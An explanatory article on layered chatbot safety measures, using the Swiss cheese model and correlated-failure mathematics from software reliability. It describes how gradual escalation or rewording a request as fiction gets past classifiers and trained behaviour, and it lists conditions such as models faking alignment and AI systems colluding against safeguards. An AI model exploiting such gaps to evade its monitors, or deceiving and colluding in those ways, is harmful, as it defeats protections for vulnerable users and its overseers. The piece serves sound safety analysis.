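# Correlated failure of layered chatbot safeguards under the Swiss cheese model

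## How chatbot safeguards are layered and what the Swiss cheese model says about them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to write fitting replies. Most people ask it for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, but some write to it when they are thinking about suicide, losing touch with reality, or awake late at night with nobody else to talk to. Chatbot makers try to protect these users with several safeguards at once. Each safeguard, or layer, is a mechanism meant to stop a harmful reply or bring in help.

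Engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. The best-known analogy for it comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The layers work well together as long as their holes are in different places. If the conversations that fool one layer tend to fool the others too, a company could use half a dozen layers and get little more protection than from the first alone.

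### One message through the layers

Suppose a user has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a divorce and then writes, "Honestly, everyone would be fine without me." This might be ordinary self-pity, or it might be the closest this person will come to saying that they are thinking of suicide. Companies handle such messages differently. The sequence described here combines common arrangements, so a given product may lack some of the steps.

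The message first reaches a classifier, a separate model that scores text for risk. Input classifiers often score only the newest message, or that message with a few turns before it, so the hour about the divorce may not affect the score. A classifier can block the message, flag it, or route the conversation to a more cautious model. A high threshold would miss this sentence, while one low enough to catch it would also raise false alarms about many people who are only complaining about their in-laws.

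The next layer is the system prompt, the standing written instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The developer might use it to tell the model to take hints of self-harm seriously and to offer the number of a crisis line. The system prompt cannot check or block messages itself and works only if the model follows it, so whatever causes the model to depart from its training in such a moment may well cause it to depart from these instructions too.

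The model then writes a reply, guided by its trained behaviour, which is how its developer has taught it to respond to risk. It works at conversation level, reading the whole exchange up to some maximum length, and it may also read notes from earlier conversations if the product has a memory feature. It is the only automatic layer that can respond with tact. It can ask the user directly about suicide, calm the situation, point to help, or refuse a dangerous request. However, it usually cannot telephone anyone, and its trained behaviour can weaken as a conversation grows long.

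A second classifier may check the draft reply, sometimes together with the message that prompted it. It can withhold the reply, cut it off halfway or replace it with a standard crisis message. This works best when the danger is visible in the words. Suppose the model has mistaken the sentence for self-pity and written something kind about how hard divorces are. A classifier that looks for harmful content would find none, because the problem is what the reply leaves out.

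Slower layers sit behind these. Account-level monitoring collects flags across days and conversations, and can restrict an account or refer it to staff. A human reviewer can then read the conversation with some understanding of its context and, if the company allows it, may notify a contact the user has named or call the emergency services.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
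| Classifier on the input | Usually one message, sometimes a few recent turns | Block, flag, redirect to another model |
| System prompt | Nothing; the model reads it along with the conversation | Steer the model's reply |
| Trained behaviour | The whole conversation, sometimes notes from earlier ones | Refuse, de-escalate, point to help |
| Classifier on the reply | The draft reply, sometimes with the message before it | Withhold, cut off, replace |
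| Account-level monitoring | Flags and patterns across conversations | Flag or restrict the account, send it to staff |
| Human review | The conversations that reach the reviewer | Judge context, close an account, alert a person |

Counting the rows in this table overstates the protection because some layers can depend on others by design. If reviewers see only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, they will miss everything the classifier misses, however skilled they are. The same holds for account-level monitoring that relies on the classifier's flags. For the sentence about being fine without me, three of the six layers could depend on a single classifier score.

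### Reason's model

The Swiss cheese model began in 1987 as a sketch on a paper napkin in a pub. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the cheese metaphor to Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official who suggested it some years later.

The theory behind the Swiss cheese model predates the cheese image. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) examined disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Most of the systems involved had elaborate safety devices, and each disaster required several causes to combine, none of them sufficient alone. Reason divided the human causes into active and latent failures. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking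 by the people at the controls, and they cause harm immediately. Latent failures, which he later renamed latent conditions, are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators introduce earlier and that lie dormant until something triggers them. To support his emphasis on latent failures, Reason cited an American nuclear industry body that had traced 180 significant events at power plants to 387 root causes, and he estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them.

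In that first version, most of the planes stood for senior decision makers, line management, working conditions and the work itself, and only the last stood for defences. Ten years later, Reason (2000) presented the simpler, now familiar drawing to doctors in *Human error*. In it, every slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a physical barrier, a surgeon or a procedure. The holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", and harm follows when they momentarily line up. Active failures open holes that soon close again. Latent conditions make errors more likely, for instance through understaffing or fatigue, and also leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as untrusted alarms or unworkable procedures.

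The distinction between active failures and latent conditions applies loosely to chatbots, but it is usable. A reviewer who closes a case too quickly commits an active failure, and so, stretching the term somewhat, does a model that misjudges one reply. Latent conditions would be choices made months earlier, such as scoring messages one at a time, defining risk to cover only explicit statements, or rewarding the product team for longer sessions. Reason thought it wiser to look for latent conditions, because nobody can predict a particular slip, but a bad definition can be found beforehand.

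### Ten layers that each fail one time in ten

Stacking imperfect layers is attractive because of a piece of arithmetic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, set it out with round numbers. Start with a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred. Now replace it with ten techniques that are each ten times worse, so that each fails one time in ten, and suppose that harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure says nothing about whether another fails on the same case, the probabilities multiply:

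0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

That is one in 10 billion. Ten poor layers have beaten one good layer by a factor of a hundred million.

Suppose instead that the failures are perfectly correlated, so each layer fails exactly when the others do. The chance that all ten fail is then one in ten, the same as for a single layer. The other nine layers add no protection, and the stack is ten times as likely to fail as the single good technique it replaced.

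Out of a million dangerous conversations, the independent stack would almost certainly stop every one, while the perfectly correlated stack would let 100,000 through. An engineer who tested each layer separately would find the same 10 per cent miss rate for all ten layers in both stacks. The only way to see the difference is to run all the layers on the same conversations and count how often they all miss together, which gives the joint miss rate. Real stacks presumably lie somewhere between the two extremes, and working out where also requires knowing the correlation between the layers' misses.

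### Whether the theory assumes independence

Many people who use the Swiss cheese model assume the first calculation, whether or not they write it down. Even careful summaries tend to imply it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random and accidents that happen when the holes align by chance. Reason's own wording also suggests independent events, because he describes holes that keep moving and only "momentarily" line up.

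The rest of Reason's work, however, describes failures that share a cause. The 1990 article borrows a distinction between types, which are general failings, and tokens, which are the particular forms they take. Deficient training is one type. It can show up as heavy workload, time pressure, ignorance of the system or a poor sense of danger, and correcting the training could remove all of these at once. One decision high in an organisation can therefore weaken many things lower down. The 2000 article adds that mishaps are far from random, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. This closely resembles the worry about shared difficulty in chatbots, where some conversations are hard for every layer no matter who built it.

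Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that the defences of a complex system are varied and spread throughout the organisation, so only something equally widespread can weaken all of them together. He thought the most likely cause was the organisation's safety culture, meaning what its people value and what they tolerate. A poor culture opens new holes in the defences and, worse, leaves known ones unrepaired. One of his examples is the Victorian Royal Navy, which judged captains by how brightly their ships shone. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. Because the whole fleet valued shine, many ships had the same hole in their defences.

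Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, pointed out that airlines around the world fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards, yet a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 ranged from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, a factor of 42. If similar slices give such different results, something must be acting on the whole stack, and Reason had little doubt that most of it was culture. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he reached that conclusion by elimination, without a measure of culture, and he conceded that national and company resources play some part.

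Reason's theory allows for a common cause, a single condition that disables several layers together, and treats it as a main route to disaster. But his claim that only culture reaches every layer applies less easily to chatbots. He was thinking of plants with defences as different as a concrete wall, a pressure valve and a shift supervisor. A chatbot's automatic layers are much more alike. Several may be language models that one company trained on similar text and that work from the same written policy about what counts as a crisis. They could share a blind spot even if the company has an excellent safety culture. How much they share in practice has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the Swiss cheese model.

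### The critics and the defence

Perneger surveyed people who use the Swiss cheese model and found that they interpret it differently. He distributed a questionnaire at a health-care quality conference and online, then analysed the answers of the 85 respondents who said they knew the model quite or very well. They saw the drawing without its labels and judged statements about the slices, the holes and the arrow. On average they agreed with Perneger's own interpretation on 15.3 of 23 statements, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. Only 31 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and 32 per cent chose adding a slice, although both fit the model. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more serious limit for chatbots is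 that none of the statements covered whether the holes line up independently, so the survey cannot show how many professionals think the model implies independence.

Other critics say that the model gives too little guidance. It has no procedure for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole in a real system, so each user has to improvise, as was done for the chatbot table above. In a 2006 review written with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could ever refute the model. He added that he had never meant it as a scientific model at that level. Because no result could contradict the model, it cannot be evidence that a stack of safeguards works.

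The sharpest criticism came from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She called the Swiss cheese model a relabelled version of the domino theory of the 1930s, in which one event sets off the next, and objected that it treats the barriers as independent and the alignment of their holes as partly random. Her own approach treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system. This has some appeal for chatbots, because every part can meet its specification while a person in danger still goes without help. In the divorce conversation, the classifier may score the sentence correctly by its own definition, the model may be as warm as its developer trained it to be, and the reply may contain nothing objectionable, so an inspector who checked each layer for a fault might not find one.

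Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason against his critics. They say the critics focus almost entirely on the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore the richer diagrams of the 1990s, several of which trace weaknesses in the defences back to management. They also point out that Leveson misread the model by taking an unsafe act to be its last event, when the last event is the accident. They value the picture because it helps people with very different training talk to each other, which is a real merit in a hospital or an airline. They are less convincing when they suggest that commercial rivalry motivates some of the criticism. Safety consultants do compete for clients, and Reason worked for a consultancy, but a critic's motives don't affect whether barriers fail together.

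Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, addresses independence more directly. Unlike a falling domino, the first barrier to fail in the cheese model does not bring down the second, which is normally expected to hold. If the barriers were independent, Hopkins writes, the chance that all of them fail at once would be exceedingly small. He grants that real barriers often fall short of full independence, and that the collapse of one sometimes causes the collapse of the rest, but he says this is not the fault of the model. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing, and hardly ever because of an extremely unlikely coincidence.

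Leveson's criticism doesn't seem to apply to Reason's theory as he developed it over the 1990s, but it does apply to the Swiss cheese drawing, which is what most people have seen. The drawing shows separate slices with separate holes and nothing connecting them.

### Defence in depth at AI companies

AI developers have adopted defence in depth by name. Dung and Mai point to an OpenAI post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that lists it among the company's core principles, and to a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on technical safety that appeals to it when discussing deliberate misuse. The same year's International AI Safety Report concludes that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs," which is a reason to want several layers. These documents mostly address dangers larger than those facing a lonely user, such as people trying to misuse a powerful model, but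 the same reasoning applies to both cases and has the same weakness.

Definitions of defence in depth differ on whether the layers must be independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the American nuclear regulator, which requires "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". The paper's own working definition requires only multiple layers, none of them relied on exclusively, though one of its recommendations again specifies independent layers. An accident described in the paper shows why independence matters. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. The paper presents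 this as a warning against relying on a handful of layers, but it is at least as good a warning about common causes of failure, because one crash defeated three of the four layers.

Dung and Mai asked which failures different AI safety techniques share. They compared seven techniques, most of them training methods, against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a developer being unwilling to spend what safety requires. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are common to several techniques, with notable variation. They therefore argue that a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest can add more to a stack than a more dependable one that fails under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and deliberately leaves out monitoring. For chatbots, it mostly concerns failures in trained behaviour, which is one row of the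 table, and does not cover the classifiers and human reviewers around it.

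## The mathematics of layers that fail together

Statisticians usually express the overlap between two layers' misses as φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes.

### From correlation to the joint miss rate

To get from φ to the joint miss rate, score a layer 1 for each dangerous conversation it misses and 0 for each one it catches. A layer with miss rate p then has an average score of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Take two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and write J for their joint miss rate. The covariance of their scores is J − p₁p₂, the amount by which the joint rate exceeds the product. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives φ:

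φ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Turning the equation round gives the joint miss rate:

J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both layers miss if they fail independently. The second term raises that probability if the layers tend to fail together, and lowers it if φ is negative. When each layer misses 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on what the first let through |
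|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

As the last column shows, at φ = 0.4 the second layer misses 46 per cent of the dangerous conversations that the first layer has let through, although it misses only 10 per cent of dangerous conversations overall. The ones the first layer has let through are the only ones where the second layer makes a difference. A φ of 0.4 is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a median of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged whether an AI agent's proposed actions were dangerous.

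Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are poor. The rate predicted by multiplication shrinks with the square of each layer's miss rate, while the amount correlation adds shrinks roughly in proportion to it. If both layers improve to a 1 per cent miss rate and φ stays at 0.4, multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01 per cent, but the true figure is 0.41 per cent, about 41 times as much. When each layer missed 10 per cent, the true figure was only 4.6 times the prediction.

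φ also needs care when the layers differ in quality. If one misses 2 per cent and the other 20 per cent, the misses can't coincide completely, because one layer has ten times as many as the other. Yang gives the highest value φ can reach, for p₁ no larger than p₂:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

A φ of 0.29 between these two layers would mean that the weaker one caught nothing the stronger one had missed, even though 0.29 looks like a modest correlation.

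### Why layers from separate teams still fail together

Layers can be correlated even if separate teams build them without communicating. In the 1980s NASA was interested in having several teams separately write the same critical program, such as flight control software, and letting the finished versions vote on each output. The hope was that the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope was too optimistic.

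Their model starts with a function θ(x). Imagine all the programmers who might have written the program; θ(x) is the proportion of them whose version would fail on input x. For a chatbot, x is a conversation and θ(x) is the chance that a layer of the usual kind misses it. Now pick two versions at random. On any given x the two picks have nothing to do with each other, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of that square over all inputs, and by the definition of variance,

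E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average. The first term on the right is multiplication's answer. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for every input. Versions from separate teams therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

One illustration uses two coins that are always tossed under the same condition but don't otherwise affect each other. Each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying these rates predicts two tails in 25 per cent of tosses. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.6².

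The gap is small there because 40 and 60 are close together, but it becomes large when most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Eckhardt and Lee tried a distribution of that shape, invented because no data existed, in which no version had difficulty with almost 99 per cent of inputs. If the versions failed independently, five of them voting would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it took seventeen. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed by experiment that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

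### Plain and gradual conversations

Risky conversations with a chatbot are presumably uneven in the same way. Suppose that 95 per cent of them are plain, with the danger stated openly, and that each of two layers misses 2 per cent of these. The other 5 per cent escalate gradually, and each layer misses 80 per cent of them. The figures are made up, but any mixture of easy and hard cases behaves similarly. Out of 10,000 risky conversations:

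| | Plain | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| First layer misses | 190 | 400 | 590 |
| Second layer misses | 190 | 400 | 590 |
| Both miss | 4 | 320 | 324 |

Each layer alone misses 5.9 per cent of conversations. If the layers failed independently, both would miss 0.059², or 0.35 per cent, which is 35 conversations in 10,000. The true rate is (0.95 × 0.02²) + (0.05 × 0.8²), or 3.24 per cent, which is 324 conversations, and all but four of them escalate gradually. The second layer catches nearly every plain conversation that the first one missed, but only a fifth of the gradual ones.

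Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, attribute the effect to difficult inputs. If one version has just failed, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In the example, gradual conversations make up 5 per cent of the total but 68 per cent of what gets past the first layer. The second layer therefore misses 55 per cent of the conversations that the first lets through, although its overall miss rate is 5.9 per cent.

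The pair has a φ of 0.52. Within plain conversations φ is zero, as it is within gradual ones, so the whole correlation comes from mixing the two kinds. φ therefore depends on the mix of conversations as well as on the layers. If 30 per cent of the conversations were gradual instead of 5, the same layers would have a φ of 0.67 and a joint miss rate of 19 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee doubted, for much the same reason, that a single correlation coefficient could capture the chance of joint failure, which varies with the input.

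Yang proposes another summary, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For two equally good layers, this number is ln J / ln p. Here it is 1.2, compared with 2 if the layers failed independently.

Adding more layers of the same kind reduces the failure rate only slowly. Each new layer catches only a fifth of the gradual conversations that remain, so reaching the 0.35 per cent predicted by multiplication for two layers would take twelve.

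Improving the layers may not help much either if they still miss the same conversations. Suppose the developers train both layers on more plain examples until neither misses any. Each layer's own miss rate drops by about a third, from 5.9 to 4 per cent, which would look like progress on a test of single layers. But the joint rate falls only from 3.24 to 3.20 per cent, and φ rises to 0.79. If the developers had instead cut one layer's misses on gradual conversations from 80 to 60 per cent, that layer's own rate would have fallen by only one percentage point, but the joint rate would have fallen to 2.44 per cent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

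The example is optimistic in assuming that the two layers miss independently within each kind of conversation. Two classifiers trained on the same data may well miss the same gradual conversations. If they missed exactly the same conversations of both kinds, the joint miss rate would equal the single-layer rate of 5.9 per cent. Shared difficulty alone produces a joint rate of 3.24 per cent, and any other weaknesses the layers share would add to it.

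Although layers with correlated failures miss more harmful conversations, they interrupt fewer harmless ones, because an alarm from any one layer can be enough to interrupt a user. Two layers that each flag 5 per cent of harmless conversations will together flag 9.75 per cent if their false alarms are independent, but only 5 per cent if the alarms coincide completely. Most users may therefore be pleased with how seldom a stack of nearly identical layers interrupts them.

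### Layers with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model every version comes from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. If developers build the two versions by different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

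The second layer in the example could be replaced with one that reads whole conversations, while the first stays the same. The new layer might miss 6 per cent of plain conversations but only 4 per cent of gradual ones. Its overall miss rate would again be 5.9 per cent, so anyone who tested the layers one at a time would see no difference from the layer it replaced. But the joint miss rate would be (0.95 × 0.02 × 0.06) + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.04), or 0.27 per cent, which is a twelfth of the old figure and lower than it would be if the layers failed independently.

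A different kind of layer can be worth having even if it performs poorly. One that misses 20 per cent of plain conversations and 30 per cent of gradual ones has an overall miss rate of 20.5 per cent, more than three times that of the layer it would replace. Paired with the first layer, it would still cut the joint miss rate from 3.24 to 1.58 per cent. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a very different method can be so unreliable that two versions produced by the better method would outperform the mixed pair.

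They are cautious about negative correlation too, and suggest that it may be a mathematical curiosity. The one experimental example they cite comes from a study in which the researchers planted the errors themselves. A more modest result is easier to rely on. All else being equal, two different methods do better on average than one method used twice, even if their difficulty functions are positively correlated. Littlewood and Miller showed that, when five layers share three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

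These results apply when a single working layer is enough to stop the harm. When two of three layers have to agree, mixing methods can do worse than using the same method in every layer. A company that acts only when two of its three classifiers flag a message therefore can't assume that mixing methods will help.

### Common causes

A common cause disables several layers together, so none of them can catch a hard case, whereas shared difficulty leaves each layer some chance of catching it. For example, an outage in a scoring service that two layers rely on would disable both, whatever the user was saying. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, and date the first modelling guideline to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

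The simplest model uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that takes out the other layer as well. Suppose that both layers miss 10 per cent and β is a tenth. One percentage point of each layer's misses then comes from the common cause, and the other nine points are independent:

0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181

The joint rate is about 1.8 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent obtained by multiplying the layers' individual failure rates. A third layer exposed to the same cause only lowers the rate to 1.07 per cent, and no number of further layers can bring it below 1 per cent. In the example of plain and gradual conversations, each extra layer removed at least a fifth of the remaining failures.

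### Pairing a complex layer with a very simple one

In one arrangement, engineers may still multiply probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it could plausibly be called free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

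Let p_A be the chance that the complex primary system fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that the simple secondary system is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that would make it fail on some demand. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect secondary fails every time the primary does. Both systems can then fail together only if the primary fails on that demand and the secondary is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of the secondary, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether a particular demand is hard for the primary. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

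If the primary fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors put the chance that the secondary is flawed at 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add an allowance for causes of failure common to both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which would double the total.

The argument avoids Eckhardt and Lee's problem because every demand is equally easy for a perfect system. No layer that has to interpret language could be called perfect. A crisis-line button that is always on the screen comes closer, since it needs no judgement and an engineer can check that it always appears. But perfection here means never failing at the critical task, and if that task is to get help to a person in danger, the button fails when the person ignores it. Its more limited advantage is that it appears whatever the user writes,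 including in conversations where the danger builds gradually and a classifier can miss it.

### Seven alignment techniques and the conditions under which they fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, three of which train a model through feedback. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) people rate the model's answers, in RLAIF another AI rates them, and in weak-to-strong generalisation a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Iterated amplification has a human break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

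The columns in the table stand for these conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety requires.
- Leap: AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deception: models learn early in training to fake agreement with their developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the safeguard.
- Spillover: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, corrupts behaviour in general.
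- Judging: it is not much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
- Transfer: lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Cost | Leap | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
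| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

"Fails" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The three feedback techniques are cheap and share nearly all their weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to their common training process. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows. By this measure, a developer who trains a chatbot first on human ratings and then on AI ratings gains very little from the second. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since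 both fail only under bad transfer. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai rank it among the most pressing problems for research.

The paper describes its analysis as highly exploratory. The table doesn't show how likely each condition is, or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate a φ or a joint miss rate from it. Two techniques with the same weakness could still fail on different cases. Some entries are also open to dispute. For example, according to the paper's text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as safe from both.

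### When someone is looking for the hole

All the calculations so far treat dangerous conversations as arriving at random from some mixture, but an intelligent adversary chooses them deliberately. Attackers look for an input that gets past every layer, and once they find it they can use it repeatedly, so it hardly matters how rare it was. On this view it is a mistake to ask how correlated the layers are, because an attacker can make them fail together even if they normally wouldn't.

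In the worked example, an attacker who has learned that gradual escalation works will use nothing else, and the two original layers will then both miss 64 per cent of attempts instead of 3.24 per cent. With three independent attempts, the attacker would get through at least once 95 per cent of the time. Yang similarly warns that results from a fixed set of test cases offer no assurance against someone who targets the cases that all the layers miss.

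In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) answer a version of this objection often heard in computer security, that whoever can defeat one defence can easily defeat two copies of it. They argue that a system's owner still needs probabilities when attacks are deliberate, because attackers don't know everything about the system and the owner doesn't know what they will try or when. They grant that things change once an intruder discovers a hole, because others may exploit it intensively until someone closes it.

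In the most ambitious kind of diversity, which they call tailored diversity, designers make each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. The replacement layer that missed only 4 per cent of gradual conversations fits that description. Against an attacker who uses only gradual escalation, it would cut the joint miss rate from 64 per cent to 3.2 per cent. The overlap between layers therefore matters against an attacker too, but the relevant number is the joint miss rate on the worst kind of conversation, which an average over all kinds will hide.

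Distressed users usually aren't trying to defeat the classifiers, even when they drift over several hours from complaining about a divorce to talking about death. The random mixture is a fair model for them, provided its proportions are right. A company might test its layers on prompts that are 95 per cent plain, while the people in most danger have gradual conversations far more often than that test assumes.

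Like an attacker who keeps trying, a person who talks to a chatbot every night gives the layers a new chance to fail each time, though without intending to. If every conversation were a fresh draw from the original mixture, with a joint miss rate of 3.24 per cent, 63 per cent of users would have at least one joint miss in 30 nights. In practice the same person probably has the same kind of conversation night after night, so the misses would affect fewer people but happen to them more often.

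Some users in crisis do search for a way past the safeguards. A person who is refused dangerous information may ask again and say that it is for a novel. Rewording a request until something works takes persistence but no technical knowledge, and the attacker's odds are the relevant ones for a person who does this.

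## What experiments and accident records from other industries show

The voting programs that Eckhardt and Lee modelled are an example of N-version programming. Reliability estimates for such systems often relied on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, and software engineers began to test that assumption in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same written requirements. The task came from an aerospace company and was part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar echoes, work out which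 of 15 geometric conditions they met, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't filter the same mistakes out of all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's. Six versions never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and even the worst failed on just under 1 per cent.

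Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated a z statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected results, of 100.51. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
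|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is most striking for the larger groups. Three or more versions failed together 704 times, but if failures were independent, the expected number would be less than one in a million tests.

In the same counts, a randomly chosen version failed on about 702 inputs in a million, and two randomly chosen versions both failed on about 13. If one correct answer is enough, adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of 54. Multiplying the versions' failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, predicts that both would fail on only 0.36 inputs in a million. The actual rate of joint failure was about 36 times that.

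Some pairs were far worse than average. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions failed on all of them and on 613 others, so it was useless as a backup for the Virginia version. The φ between the two is only 0.59, but that is the highest value possible for two programs with those failure rates.

### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Their examples of unshared faults are ordinary slips, such as typing the wrong index when picking an item from a list. Most of the shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact mathematics, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so some borderline cases came out wrong. Another shared fault was in a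 test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

The requirements don't seem to have been the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed their ambiguities. Knight and Leveson attributed these two faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. The programmers gave surprisingly similar accounts of which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for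 everyone.

Testing may also miss shared faults. A compiler or a routine test is likely to catch a typo, but a misconception common among programmers is probably also common among the people who write the tests.

### The dispute

The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that UCLA's own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, calling one of Avizienis's statements "truly outrageous".

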